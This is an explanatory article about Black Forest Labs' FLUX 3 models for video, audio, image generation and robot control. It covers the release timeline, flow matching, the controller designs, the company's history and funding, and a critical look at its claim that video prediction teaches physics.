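# FLUX 3: Black Forest Labs' multimodal model for media generation and robotics

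## What was released, and the ideas needed to follow it

FLUX 3 is a family of generative AI models announced on 23 July 2026 by Black Forest Labs, a company in Freiburg, Germany, known for its image generators. Earlier FLUX models produced still images. FLUX 3 also produces video with sound, and Black Forest Labs and a partner have used it as the basis for controlling robots. The company uses one model for both media and robotics because it believes a network must learn a good deal about how objects move and respond to touch to predict realistic video. If that is true, a robot can learn much of what it needs from video and will need fewer robot recordings, which are slow and expensive to collect.

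### The July announcement

Black Forest Labs' announcement post, *FLUX 3*, describes one network that learns from images, video and audio at the same time. Each of these kinds of data is called a modality. VentureBeat's *Black Forest Labs launches FLUX 3 capable of generating images* contrasts this with a product that puts three separate models behind one interface. The model takes its instructions as text, and the company hopes that a later generation will also predict language in the same network.

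The summary line of the company's press release, *Black Forest Labs Unveils FLUX 3* (2026), lists action prediction as a fourth jointly trained modality, while the post names three. The company probably added action prediction to the training later, since its *FLUX 3 x mimic* (2026), which appeared the same day, describes a large training run in which it made this addition and observed the effect on video quality.

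The main advertised capability was generating video clips of up to 20 seconds, with the sound generated alongside the picture. A user can start from a written prompt, a first image, or several keyframes, which are images fixed at chosen moments in the clip. The model fills in the motion between keyframes. It can also continue an existing clip with its sound, or carry a character from a reference clip into a new scene. For sequences of several minutes, the company uses software that chains clips together.

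Black Forest Labs had given mimic robotics, a Swiss company that builds robots for factory work, early access to FLUX 3. Together they built FLUX-mimic, a robot controller based on FLUX 3, and the carmaker Audi was testing it. Black Forest Labs described building a controller on FLUX 3 as one of two ways to generate robot actions. The other was to have FLUX 3 predict the actions itself.

The launch plan had four parts, each with an early-access phase before general release:

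- FLUX 3 Video, for generating and editing video and audio, through the company's programming interface (API) or through private access to the model's weights, the numbers that a network learns in training.
- FLUX 3 Action, along with FLUX-mimic, for selected research and commercial partners.
- FLUX 3 Image, for generating and editing images, on the same terms as Video.
- FLUX 3 Dev, a version with open weights covering video, audio, images and actions. Open weights are weights that anyone may download, under a licence that can still restrict their use.

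Black Forest Labs gave no parameter count for FLUX 3 (the number of weights, the usual measure of a model's size) and promised technical details for later. VentureBeat found no prices, service commitments or image benchmarks, and no account of how the company had run its video comparisons or how many people had rated the clips. The company had not yet specified a licence, size or hardware requirements for FLUX 3 Dev.

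Black Forest Labs says FLUX 3 learned from tens of millions of hours of general video and hundreds of thousands of hours of people and robots handling objects, so the second kind makes up roughly 1% of the total. Video prediction took over 95% of the computation. Nobody could work out the model's size or repeat the training from these figures.

### Releases from August to December

| Date in 2026 | Release | What became available |
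| --- | --- | --- |
| 23 July | FLUX 3 Early Access | Video and action prediction, for applicants and partners whom the company approved |
| 4 August | FLUX 3 Video | Video generation for general use, through the API and selected partners |
| 22 September | FLUX 3 Action | A robot-control model with 7 billion parameters and open weights |
| 1 October | FLUX 3 Image | Image generation and editing |
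| 15 October | FLUX 3 Image Klein | A smaller image model with 5.6 billion parameters and open weights |
| 3 December | FLUX 3.1 Image | A successor to FLUX 3 Image, built for speed |

The releases did not exactly follow the plan announced in July. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Video, Part 1* (2026) introduced the August version of the video model, which offered less than the plan had listed. It generated video at 720p and reached 1080p by upscaling, and the company left generation from combinations of image, video and audio references for a later release. The plan had also offered action prediction to selected partners, but Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) came with weights that anyone could download.

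FLUX 3 Dev had not appeared by late November. Black Forest Labs' catalogue at that time listed two open-weight models from the FLUX 3 generation, Image Klein and Action. The company's central claim is about a network that handles all the media together. The closest model outsiders can download to check that claim is FLUX 3 Action, which derives from that network and predicts video along with robot movements.

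### Tokens and the compressed space

Generators in the FLUX line work on compressed images rather than directly on pixels. A separate network, called an autoencoder, converts between the two. Its encoder turns an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, and its decoder turns such a grid back into an image that looks nearly the same. The space of possible grids is called latent space. The generator works entirely in this space, and the decoder turns the finished grid into pixels.

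The system then cuts the compressed grid into tokens, small pieces that the network processes together. *Self-Supervised Flow Matching for Scalable Multi-Modal Synthesis* (Chefer, Esser and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the training method behind FLUX 3, includes experiments on images of 256 by 256 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each image holds 196,608 numbers. The autoencoder used there reduces them to a 32-by-32 grid with four numbers in each cell, or 4,096 numbers, 48 times fewer. Each two-by-two block of cells becomes one token, so the network receives the image as 256 tokens of 16 numbers each.

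Video and sound go through the same procedure, each with its own autoencoder. Everything is then a sequence of tokens, so one network can process video and sound together. Black Forest Labs says audio makes up less than 0.5% of the tokens in a 720p video with sound. Robot actions are similarly compact, since a short list of numbers, such as joint angles, can describe a robot's state at any moment. This is part of why the company thinks adding sound and action to a model that can already handle video takes little extra computation.

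### Flow matching

FLUX 3 generates by flow matching, a way of training in which a network learns the direction that leads from random noise to real data. The version that Chefer and colleagues use starts with a real example, x_0 (the 256 tokens of one image, say), and a sample of pure noise of the same size, x_1, with every number drawn from a bell curve around zero. The training procedure picks a value t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

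x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·x_1

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean data and at t = 1 it is pure noise. As t grows, the mixture moves from one to the other along a straight line at a constant velocity, which is the derivative of x_t with respect to t:

v = x_1 − x_0

The network receives the mixture x_t, the value of t and usually a prompt, and must output v. It never receives x_0 and x_1 separately. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the network's output and the true x_1 − x_0 over a huge number of examples, noise samples and values of t.

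Suppose the data is a single number, 2, the noise is −1 and t = 0.25. The mixture is 0.75·2 + 0.25·(−1) = 1.25, and the velocity is −1 − 2 = −3. A well-trained network would receive 1.25 and output −3. Moving against the velocity for the remaining distance t recovers the data: 1.25 − 0.25·(−3) = 2.

Generation runs this process in reverse. It starts at t = 1 with fresh noise and no x_0, because the image does not exist yet. The network estimates a velocity, the program moves the sample a short way in the opposite direction, and the network estimates the velocity again from the new position. This repeats until t reaches 0, and the decoder then turns the result into pixels or sound.

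The short moves are necessary because the first estimate is poor. Suppose the data contain two values, 2 and −2, equally often, and the starting noise is −1. At t = 1 the sample is equally likely to have come from either value. The velocity would be −3 if it came from 2 and 1 if it came from −2, and a network that minimises squared error outputs the average, −1. One full step then gives −1 − 1·(−1) = 0, which is halfway between the two values and never occurs in the data. In an image, this kind of averaging produces a blur. With four steps of 0.25, the first step reaches only −0.75. A sample there has about a 79% probability of having come from −2, so the average velocity changes sign and the next steps lead to −0.89, −1.44 and finally −2.

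Each step requires a full pass through the network, so using fewer steps makes generation faster. *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (Black Forest Labs, 2026) describes a base version that takes 50 steps per image and a distilled version, trained to reproduce a slower model's output in fewer steps, that takes 16. On the fastest chip in the comparison, NVIDIA measured 1.7 seconds per image for the base version and 0.55 for the distilled one, a ratio nearly the same as that of the step counts. Speed matters even more for a robot that has to react while things are moving, and one version of FLUX 3 Action produces its output in a single step.

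### Backbone, features and fine-tuning

The network passes tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer replaces every token's numbers with new ones, computed using information from the other tokens. These intermediate numbers are the network's features, or its representation of the input. If a video shows a cup sliding off a table, a network can better predict what happens next if its features encode that there is a cup, that it is moving, and that the table no longer supports it.

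Nobody labels any of this for the network. It develops such features, to the extent that it does, because they improve its predictions. The features may still encode the information in a tangled form that another program can hardly use. Black Forest Labs itself distinguishes between how good a model's picture of the world is and how accessible that picture is in its features. Self-Flow, the company's training method, aims to improve both by adding a second task to flow matching, in which the network predicts its own features from a noisier view of the same input.

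Accessible features matter because of how developers build specialised models. The first and most expensive stage is pretraining, in which a network learns from a very large and varied collection of data with no particular application in view. The resulting network can serve as a backbone, a base on which people build models for narrower jobs. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples from the job itself. In robotics these are mostly demonstrations, in which a person guides the robot through a task while the system records the camera images and the movements.

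Black Forest Labs says FLUX 3 Action was trained in three stages: pretraining on video, images and audio; a middle stage on video and actions together; and fine-tuning for a particular robot body and the commands it accepts. Developers can also freeze the backbone, leaving its weights unchanged, and train only a small new network that takes its features as input. Freezing the backbone is a stricter test of what it learned in pretraining, because it cannot learn the task from the demonstrations.

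### Three kinds of robot controller

A learned robot controller takes in camera images, an instruction such as "put the seal in the tray", and often the robot's joint positions. It outputs movements, usually in short sequences. Three designs that come up repeatedly in connection with FLUX 3 differ in the data used to pretrain the backbone and in what the controller has to predict.

To build a vision-language-action model (VLA), developers take a network pretrained on images and text and fine-tune it on robot demonstrations. The resulting model predicts only actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, writes this as π(A_t | o_t), the probability of the actions A given the observation o at time t. The survey also relays the criticism that a VLA's only training signal about physics comes from the robot's actions.

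A video-action model (VAM) combines a pretrained video generator with a smaller network, called the action expert or action decoder, that turns the generator's features into movements. This use of the term comes from *mimic-video* (2025). Its controller starts generating a video of the task being done successfully, but stops before the video is fully generated. FLUX-mimic follows the same approach.

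FLUX 3 Action is a world action model (WAM), a model that predicts future video and future actions together. It therefore learns from both what the robot did and what happened next. In the notation of *EVO-WAM* (2026), a WAM samples a pair (V, A), where V is the future video and A is the future actions, given the instruction and what the robot has observed so far. The name comes from "world model", a model that predicts how a scene will change, including in response to actions.

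Papers draw the boundary between the last two differently. The July 2026 tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* classes four designs as world action models. In one of them, a controller works from a video model's features, a design that *mimic-video* calls a video-action model. *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026) separates "cascaded" designs, where a video model passes information to a separate action module, from "joint" ones. *LaLa-World* (2026), however, uses "unified video-action models" for systems that predict frames and actions jointly.

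So the label alone does not show how a given system works. A more useful distinction is whether the controller has to predict future video while the robot is moving, because that prediction takes time. FLUX 3 Action has to do this, while Fast-WAM, one of the joint designs that *Native Action-Prior Learning* describes, predicts video only during training and outputs only actions when it runs on a robot. Designs also differ in what they predict. According to *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026), world action models typically predict compressed future frames, which still include background, texture and lighting that a robot reaching for a part may have little use for. Some newer models predict features or depth instead.

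## How Black Forest Labs moved from images to world models

Robin Rombach and Andreas Blattmann, two of the founders of Black Forest Labs, had worked on image and video generators before they started the company in 2024. They promised a video model on the day the company launched, but did not mention robots publicly until much later.

### Latent diffusion and Stable Diffusion

*From The Forest to The Stratosphere*, a profile by Germany's trade and investment agency, GTAI, describes the founders' careers. Rombach studied physics at Heidelberg and joined the university's computer vision group for his doctorate. In 2021 he moved with the group to LMU Munich, where he, Blattmann and others developed latent diffusion with Björn Ommer, the group's professor.

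Diffusion models, an older method related to flow matching, also turn noise into an image step by step. Latent diffusion does this in an autoencoder's compressed space instead of on pixels, and FLUX still works in a compressed space. The change saved a good deal of computation in training, according to *Stanford CS153 Frontier Systems*, Summify's summary of a lecture Blattmann gave in spring 2026.

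Rombach then joined the British company Stability AI and took part of the team with him. They co-developed Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator based on latent diffusion, and later Stable Video Diffusion, which came out in November 2023. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) interviewed Rombach and Blattmann about the video model for its podcast. One chapter of the episode, titled "Understanding physics through AI video", takes up about a minute of a conversation that lasts more than 25. The idea behind FLUX 3 therefore existed before the company did, though not yet as a business plan.

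The team left Stability AI in spring 2024, as The Decoder's *Former Stable Diffusion developers launch Flux, a new image model challenging Midjourney* recounts.

### From FLUX.1 to FLUX.2 klein

Black Forest Labs (2024) announced its launch and its first models, FLUX.1, on 1 August 2024. FLUX.1 had 12 billion parameters and used flow matching in place of ordinary diffusion. It was a transformer, a network that works on tokens, and some of its layers handled text and image tokens together. It also used rotary positional embeddings, which encode each token's position. These choices suit a later move to video fairly well, since a video can be treated as a longer sequence of tokens with time as an extra coordinate.

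In their announcement, the founders called FLUX.1 the foundation for upcoming text-to-video systems and promised high definition and "unprecedented speed". Almost two years later, the company released FLUX 3. In *Black Forest Labs releases FLUX 3*, van Weelie (2026) identifies it as the company's first public video model.

FLUX.1 Kontext, released in May 2025, added editing. Given an image and a written instruction, it was meant to make the requested change and keep the rest of the image the same. Meta's Emu Edit and OpenAI's gpt-image-1 could already edit images. Rombach told Lazarus (2026), in *The AI startup that has quietly become one of Europe’s most valuable*, that Kontext was the first model to do so while keeping a character consistent, so that an edited photo of you would still look like you. "First" is generous given those earlier models, and editing models of that period still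 sometimes altered faces or backgrounds they should have left alone. Keeping a character consistent is harder in video, because a 20-second clip has to show the same face through hundreds of frames. FLUX 3 is also supposed to carry a character from a reference clip into a new scene.

FLUX.2 followed in November 2025. TestingCatalog's *Black Forest Labs launches FLUX.2 image models* reports that it could use up to ten reference images at once, edit at up to 4 megapixels and render text well enough for infographics. It paired a flow-matching transformer with a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model, which was trained on images and text. TestingCatalog credits this pairing with better spatial reasoning and knowledge of the world.

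FLUX.2 got some of its knowledge of the world from a network trained on text and pictures, whereas for its successor, FLUX 3, the company argues that predicting video teaches a network how things behave. FLUX.2 also let users directly control a figure's pose. NVIDIA helped optimise FLUX.2 for its graphics cards and cut the memory the model needed by 40% by storing its numbers at lower precision.

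The last step before FLUX 3 was FLUX.2 klein, a smaller model distilled from FLUX.2 and released in January 2026. It could produce or edit an image in under a second, which is fast enough to adjust a picture interactively and similar to the speed robot controllers need.

AI Engineer's *Black Forest Labs* (2026) summarises a talk in which Stephen Batifol, who works with developers at Black Forest Labs, presented these four releases as steps toward "visual intelligence". The company uses this term for models that understand scenes as well as generate them, and Batifol included robotics and action prediction in it. He also showed a robot demonstration that used Self-Flow.

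None of the four models generated video or robot movements, and all of them make sense as products for people who want pictures, so the line from them to FLUX 3 may be easier to see in hindsight. The company also seems to have trained FLUX 3 from scratch rather than from their weights, since Black Forest Labs (2026) answered "None" under model dependencies in the summary of training data that EU law requires. It probably reused the method and drew on several years of experience in running it at scale.

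### Funding, customers and staff

Andreessen Horowitz led the $31 million seed round that the company announced with FLUX.1. It also led a later Series A, which the company did not disclose until 1 December 2025. That day, Black Forest Labs (2025) announced a $300 million Series B at a valuation of $3.25 billion, led by the investment firm AMP and Salesforce Ventures. The company put its total funding at over $450 million, so the Series A and any other funding it had not announced came to roughly $120 million.

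The valuation was lower than some had expected. In September, Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Black Forest Labs in Funding Talks at $4 Billion Value* (2025) had reported that the round might quadruple the company's valuation to about $4 billion. No newer round has become public. In late November 2026, the company's recruitment page, *Work at the frontier of visual intelligence*, still listed a valuation of $3.25 billion and funding of $450 million.

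Revenue figures are older and come from anonymous sources. The Mainstream (2025) reported annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of continuing contracts and subscriptions, of $96.3 million as of August 2025. It also reported that the company had contracts worth about $300 million in total, with customers including Adobe, Canva, Snap and Meta. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Pay $140 Million to Use Black Forest Labs AI* (2025), Meta committed $35 million for the first year and $105 million for the second. Meta's $140 million is therefore nearly half of the total contract value, and its second-year payment would exceed the company's annual recurring revenue as of August 2025.

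In February 2026 the company declined to give Lazarus exact revenue numbers, but Rombach said roughly half of revenue came from usage-based products and half from enterprise licences. The latest figure in the research firm Sacra's August 2026 profile was still from 2025, so there is no current revenue figure for judging whether FLUX 3 has improved the company's finances.

Before FLUX 3, Black Forest Labs' known customers bought image technology. Adobe built FLUX into Photoshop, and Deutsche Telekom used it in marketing campaigns. Quartz reported that xAI's chatbot Grok ran its image tool on a FLUX model in 2024. The partnership with the carmaker Mercedes-Benz also concerned AI models for marketing, not for factories.

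The company did all this with a small staff, though sources differ on its size. Air Street Press' *Black Forest Labs raises $300M to power frontier visual intelligence*, a post by one of the company's investors, described growth from 15 to more than 40 people in under a year. Black Forest Labs' website gave about 50 in May 2026, GTAI's profile gives 70, and van Weelie gave about 100 at the July launch. The company may have hired quickly before the launch, but the figure of 100 comes only from van Weelie's article on a consultancy's blog.

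### An extension of the roadmap, or a second market

In its July post about FLUX-mimic, Black Forest Labs called robotics "a natural extension of our roadmap" and denied that it had changed direction. Part of the reasoning is that if video takes nearly all the training computation and actions add little, a company that builds a video model has already done most of the training for a robot model.

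The reasons for the move may also have been commercial. Image generation has many suppliers, some of them far larger than Black Forest Labs, and good models are available for free. Video models cost much more to train. A company in this position would want a second group of customers to help cover that cost, and would have reason to say its model understands the world whether or not its research had been heading in that direction.

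The founders' statements from before July 2026 support the first explanation much better for video than for robots. The company planned to work on video from the first day. The founding announcement, however, defined the company's mission as generative models for media and did not mention robots. Its lead investors, Midha, Mascorro and colleagues (2024), similarly wrote in *Investing in Black Forest Labs* of building the best open visual models for developers. Rombach's talk that October, listed as Stanford's *From Latent Diffusion to FLUX and Beyond*, was subtitled "Scaling Efficient Content Creation". A year later, Eulerpool's *Black Forest Labs* (2025), relaying a Handelsblatt report, still described video as the company's next market.

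The emphasis shifted around the Series B, when Rombach spoke of a move from generation toward understanding. Air Street's post mentioned simulation for robotics, which is still well short of controlling a robot. In a February 2026 interview with Lazarus, the founders treated images as an entry point, and Rombach hoped that FLUX would power "purely visual agents" and richer simulation by 2028. Blattmann went further in a Stanford lecture that spring, discussing generative models that interact with the physical world and suggesting that learning from raw sensory data may work better than giving a model explicit 3D representations.

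By July, Black Forest Labs had made its robotics plan public. StationLM's *Open Source Wins, AGI Is Here, and Scorsese's AI Toolkit* (2026), a summary of a podcast published 13 days before the FLUX 3 announcement, describes Rombach's explanation of how image and video models are converging with action prediction. The research must have started earlier, since the Self-Flow paper already included simulated robot tasks.

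These interviews took place in friendly settings. Anjney Midha hosted the 2023 podcast as a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, co-wrote that firm's explanation of its seed investment, and later co-led the Series B through AMP. CS 153 (2026) lists him as one of the Stanford course's two instructors. An investor has little reason to press the founders on whether they moved into robotics because of competition.

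Black Forest Labs seems to have faced competitive pressure from the start. Its founding announcement compared FLUX.1 with Midjourney, DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3, and the company made one version free for any use, including commercial use. Blattmann told Lazarus that open releases are a good way of "extending a funnel", meaning that they bring in users who may later pay. Such releases also help to make basic image generation cheap. In December 2025, Dakota's *Inside Black Forest Labs’ $300M Series B* named as risks rising computing costs and developers of general multimodal models pushing further into image generation.

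Investors, meanwhile, were putting a great deal of money into robotics. Bloomberg Government's *AI Robotics Lab in Talks to Nab $1 Billion* (2026) reported in March that Physical Intelligence, a two-year-old company that builds robot-control models, was discussing a valuation of more than $11 billion, about twice its valuation four months earlier. Black Forest Labs, which is about the same age, had been valued at less than a third of the proposed amount.

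Other companies are already building robotics models, though. Air Street, an investor in Black Forest Labs, wrote after the FLUX 3 launch that it had seen about two dozen robotics companies in 2026 and that half were building models for manipulating objects. Most of those had settled on similar vision-language-action designs. Air Street saw this as an opening for small teams, which could build on a video model and so need fewer robot recordings, but its investment gives it a financial interest in that view.

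The image business was growing when the robotics plan appeared, which is the strongest evidence against seeing the plan as a retreat. Rombach said investors had wanted to put in considerably more than the Series B could take, and the Meta contract was due to triple in its second year. The company also kept courting media customers. PetaPixel's *Director Martin Scorsese Joins AI Image Startup Black Forest Labs* (2026) reported in June that Scorsese had become an adviser, interested mainly in storyboards. Three of the five releases after the July announcement were image models.

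The founders probably wanted to build video models from the start and had some interest in what such models learn about physics. Robotics probably became a definite goal later, once there was research to support it and a commercial reason to pursue it. Training video models is expensive, which strengthens both the scientific and the commercial motive, so it is hard to tell from the company's products which mattered more.

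NVIDIA and Runway have also built robot controllers based on video models, Cosmos 3 and Praxis-1 respectively. Runway sells video tools to filmmakers and other creators, so it has much the same reason as Black Forest Labs to look for a second market. NVIDIA makes chips and does not depend on selling images, so its interest is better evidence that the idea has some technical appeal of its own. However, NVIDIA profits from any approach that needs a lot of computation, and it is an investor in Black Forest Labs. All three companies could still lose money on robotics, and Black Forest Labs has not published any revenue from it.

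## The company's case for one model of sight, sound and action

Black Forest Labs gave its FLUX 3 announcement the title "Real World Models", and both the media products and the robotics plan depend on the argument behind that phrase. The company spreads the argument over several posts. In its strongest form it has five premises:

1. Images, video, sound and robot actions are partial records of the same physical events.
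2. A network that learns these records together learns more about the events than it would from any one of them, because the records have to agree.
3. A network cannot predict video convincingly without learning about contact, motion and weight.
4. Robot actions are one more record of those events, with far fewer numbers than video, so a network that already predicts video has comparatively little left to learn.
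5. The network's features hold this knowledge in a form that a robot controller can use.

If all five premises are true, one backbone can serve both media and robots. The fifth hardly appears in the company's slogans, but Black Forest Labs acknowledges in its post on FLUX-mimic that the robotics plan depends on it.

Other companies make similar arguments. In June 2026 NVIDIA described Cosmos 3 as a single system that processes and generates language, images, video, audio and actions. FLUX 3 does not generate language. VentureBeat's *Black Forest Labs launches FLUX 3* notes that Google credits its video model Gemini Omni with an intuitive grasp of gravity and fluid dynamics. All three companies have a commercial interest in the idea, and critics dispute several of its premises.

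### One event, four records

When a robot pushes a plastic connector into a housing until a latch inside snaps shut, a camera, a microphone and the robot's log can each record part of what happens.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image | The connector sits in the opening, correctly aligned | Whether it is going in or coming out, and whether the latch has closed |
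| Video | The connector slides in, slows down and stops | Whether it stopped because it latched or because it jammed |
| Sound | Something clicked, and when | Which object clicked |
| Robot actions | The hand moved down several millimetres and then held still | What the hand was holding, and what happened to it |

Black Forest Labs calls each medium a projection of one underlying reality, made by a sensor that loses some of the information. Language, in its account, instead connects what the sensors pick up with goals and instructions. For example, a network could follow the instruction "push until it clicks" only if it had some idea of how a click relates to pushing.

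The first premise is close to self-evident for a raw recording, but less safe for the videos people post, where music or narration often replaces the sound of the event. If seeing the picture did not help a network predict the soundtrack across most of the training data, the two would not be serving as records of the same events. That would be a fault in the data rather than in the company's view of the world, but the network learns only from the data.

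### How one record could improve another

The second premise depends on how a network handles tokens from different media. In a video with sound, the network can use any picture or sound token when it estimates the velocity for any other. Suppose noise hides the frames in which the connector stops. If some of the click remains in the sound tokens, the network can use it to work out when the movement ended, which reduces its error on the picture tokens. Over many examples, training strengthens the connections that make this possible.

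The hope is that the network learns a feature for something like "the part has latched", which helps it predict both picture and sound. Air Street applies the same example to generation, saying that a part clicking into a housing should sound different from one landing on the floor, and that the sound should come at the visible moment of impact. But a network could instead learn a much simpler rule, such as that sharp noises go with sudden stops, which would improve its predictions without a feature for latching.

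Chefer and colleagues note that a network that learns several media has to divide its capacity among them. In their experiments, giving one medium more weight in training tended to make the network worse at the others. So the second premise holds only if the gain from shared information is larger than the loss from sharing the network.

A fair test would train two networks of the same size on the same videos with the same amount of computation, one on video alone and one on the other media as well. If both predicted video equally well, the other media would not have helped with that task. Chefer and colleagues ran a small, roughly similar comparison. Prior training on all three media helped a network generate video with sound, although the audio in that training was music unrelated to the videos.

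By October, Black Forest Labs had extended the claim to still images. It wrote that motion from video and information about events from audio help FLUX 3 Image Klein produce images that "feel grounded in the real world". This is plausible for a photograph of a splash or a person in mid-jump, but less obviously so for a poster or a logo. Testing the claim would require comparing Klein with an otherwise identical model trained only on images. Outperforming other companies' image models is not enough to confirm it, because those models also differ in size and training data.

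### What video prediction has to teach

The third premise matters most because without it there would be little reason to expect a video generator to be useful for robots. Black Forest Labs writes that a model "has no choice but to learn contact, motion, weight, cause and effect", because a mistake in any of these makes the video look wrong. For example, someone lifting a full bucket leans away from it, and the water keeps moving for a moment after the bucket stops. A model that had learned only what buckets look like would get these details wrong in most clips.

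Black Forest Labs says that video prediction takes over 95% of FLUX 3's training computation and that sound makes up under 0.5% of the tokens in a 720p clip. The experiments by Chefer and colleagues help explain these figures. The autoencoders they used turned 45 frames of video, each 192 pixels high, into about 3,000 tokens and the matching two seconds of sound into 48, so sound was about 1.6% of the total. At 720p, the same autoencoders would produce about 43,000 tokens for the picture and still 48 for the sound, or roughly 0.1%. FLUX 3 may use different autoencoders, but the proportions would probably be similar.

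These figures support the company's argument that adding sound and actions takes little extra compute. They are weaker support for the idea that a model learns physics from video, because a second of video takes the same compute to process whether it shows a collision or a blank wall.

The training data included tens of millions of hours of general video. It also included hundreds of thousands of hours of people and robots handling objects, which Air Street counts as part of that total and Black Forest Labs lists separately. Either way, this material makes up about 1% of the total hours.

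That 1% complicates the argument. The company chose this footage of hands and grippers at work to prepare the model for robotics, and even 100,000 hours is more than eleven years of it. If a robot controller based on FLUX 3 does well, it could be because of the general video or the manipulation footage. Training a version without the manipulation footage would separate the two. If most of the benefit then disappeared, that would count against the idea that any convincing video generator learns what a robot needs.

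"No choice" is also too strong, because training penalises other errors besides mistakes in physics. Flow matching adds up the error over all the tokens, and the latch closing inside a housing takes up very few of them. Chefer and colleagues, most of whom work at Black Forest Labs, suggest that because neighbouring video frames are so alike, a model can copy from one frame to the next instead of learning anything meaningful. They designed Self-Flow partly to discourage this. Some physical quantities also hardly show up on camera. Pressing harder on a connector that is already in place may break the part but changes almost nothing in the picture.

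FLUX 3 also generates animation, in which a character can run off a cliff and hang in the air before falling. So at best, the model learns when ordinary physics applies.

The clearest evidence against the third premise would be videos that people find convincing even though the physics is wrong. Preference ratings would not reveal these errors, because viewers who miss a mistake will not mark the clip down. According to VentureBeat, neither Black Forest Labs nor Google had published a benchmark of physical understanding when FLUX 3 launched. Outsiders can now test this to some extent, because the version of FLUX 3 Video that Black Forest Labs released in August can continue up to four seconds of existing footage. A researcher could film two objects colliding, cut the clip just before the impact and compare the model's continuation with what really happened. Objects that look the same but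 differ in weight would make the test harder.

### The run that added actions

Black Forest Labs describes actions as having the same "shape" as audio, in that they are a few numbers about the robot's state, closely tied to what its cameras record. If that is right, a model trained on video should only need to learn how the new numbers relate to what it has already learned. The company reasoned that adding actions would disrupt the model temporarily but do no lasting harm.

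The company reports a large training run that fits this expectation. After it added action prediction to the training, human ratings of the generated video fell by up to 10%, both for clips made from text and for those made from a starting image. After 3,500 steps (updates of the network's weights), the ratings were back at their earlier level, and the model could also predict actions.

The run is evidence against the serious worry that video and actions would compete for space in the network, making a single model for both worse at video. Raters found no lasting loss in video quality at the scale of this run.

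The company reports that video quality returned to its old level but did not rise above it, so the result does not show that learning actions improved the video. Even a rise would have been hard to interpret, because 3,500 more training steps might have improved the video without any actions. Comparing the model with a second copy trained for the same number of steps on video alone would show whether learning actions had helped, made no difference or held the video back slightly.

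The result does not fully support what Rombach told VentureBeat, that "each training modality strengthens the others" and that actions reveal causal relationships. There is good reason to think actions might do so. A video of a connector sliding into a housing does not show whether the hand pushed it or followed it down, but with a log of the robot's commands, a model can learn which movements follow from which commands. If actions do add this kind of knowledge, the benefit should most likely appear in videos of robots and hands at work, and general ratings of video quality might not detect it.

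The recovery also doesn't prove that the model treats actions as another view of the same events. A large network could have learned them using spare capacity, with little connection to what it had learned about video, and the ratings would still have recovered. The strength of the evidence depends largely on the model's size, the share of action data in the training mix and the quality of the predicted actions. The company gives none of these figures in its account of the run.

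A better test of the fourth premise would measure whether training on video helps a model learn actions. The company could train one network on actions after video and another of the same size on actions from the start, then compare how many robot recordings each needed to reach the same success rate. If the numbers were about equal, it would make little sense to call actions "one more view" of what the model had already learned. Actions also vary more than sound does, since each type of robot has its own joints and commands, while microphones record a click in much the same form everywhere. Ordinary videos also come with no record of actions.

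### Two routes to robot actions

Black Forest Labs has tried both native prediction, where FLUX 3 predicts the actions itself, and a separate action decoder that takes the backbone's features as input.

Native prediction began as a small experiment by Chefer and colleagues. They took a network that had learned images, video and audio, replaced the layers through which sound entered and left with new ones for actions, and kept everything in between. The network took an image of the scene and an instruction, and predicted 49 video frames together with six action vectors of seven numbers each. A simulated robot carried out all six actions, the simulator produced a new image, and the process repeated. The run with 3,500 steps of recovery used this approach at a much larger scale. FLUX 3 Action also uses it, although Black Forest Labs added actions only after pretraining the backbone.

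FLUX-mimic uses a separate decoder, a method that *mimic-video* introduced with a video model from NVIDIA. This method depends on the fifth premise because the decoder can only use information contained in the backbone's features. *mimic-video* tested how much they contain by giving a decoder features from either the future that the video model had predicted or the real future, taken from a recording of an expert doing the task. The robot succeeded almost every time with the real future, even when the video model had received no extra training on robot footage. It did worse with predicted futures, though training the video model on robot footage helped.

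So the features seem to contain enough information to recover a movement, and the harder part is predicting the right future. The result only partly supports the fifth premise, because video of an expert already shows the robot's arm making the correct movement, and a decoder can follow the arm without any information about weight or friction.

Freezing the backbone gives a more direct test. If a decoder trained on frozen FLUX 3 features needed as many demonstrations as one trained on features from an image-and-text model, either the backbone would lack the knowledge or the decoder would be unable to use it. Early robot results from Black Forest Labs and mimic suggest that the FLUX 3 decoder needs fewer demonstrations.

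The claim that one backbone serves media and robots means different things under the two routes. In the native run, a single set of weights generated video and predicted actions, which is the stronger version of the claim. A frozen backbone with a decoder attached also meets that standard, and its video quality cannot suffer because its weights do not change. But Black Forest Labs got its best results with FLUX-mimic by training the backbone and decoder together, which leaves the backbone different from the one that generates video for customers. FLUX 3 Action is also a separate model with its own weights. Customers can therefore use a family of specialised models with a common origin, rather than a single model. This approach would still save a great deal of money if pretraining accounts for as much of the cost as the company says.

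## Rival views on video, understanding and robot control

Black Forest Labs' argument has critics at nearly every step. Some researchers deny that a network has to learn physics to make realistic video. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, agrees that machines should learn from video but thinks generating pictures is the wrong way to do it. The robotics company Physical Intelligence builds its controllers on models of images and text. Other groups start from image or video generators but have found that a robot may need much less video prediction than FLUX 3 Action performs.

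### Realistic video with unreliable physics

Kang and colleagues (2025) trained video models on clips from a two-dimensional physics simulator that let them set each object's speed, mass and size, then tested the models on values outside the training range. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: making the models larger did not let them extrapolate, and their clips mimicked the closest training case. A model that had learned how a ball keeps its speed should have had little trouble with a slightly faster ball.

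Physics-IQ, the benchmark from *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), compares generated clips with 396 recordings of real experiments. A clip can therefore lose marks for differing from the recording even if its outcome is physically possible. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark in *Physics-IQ Verified* and revised 57.6% of its samples. When they ranked six models again, roughly a quarter of the model pairs swapped order.

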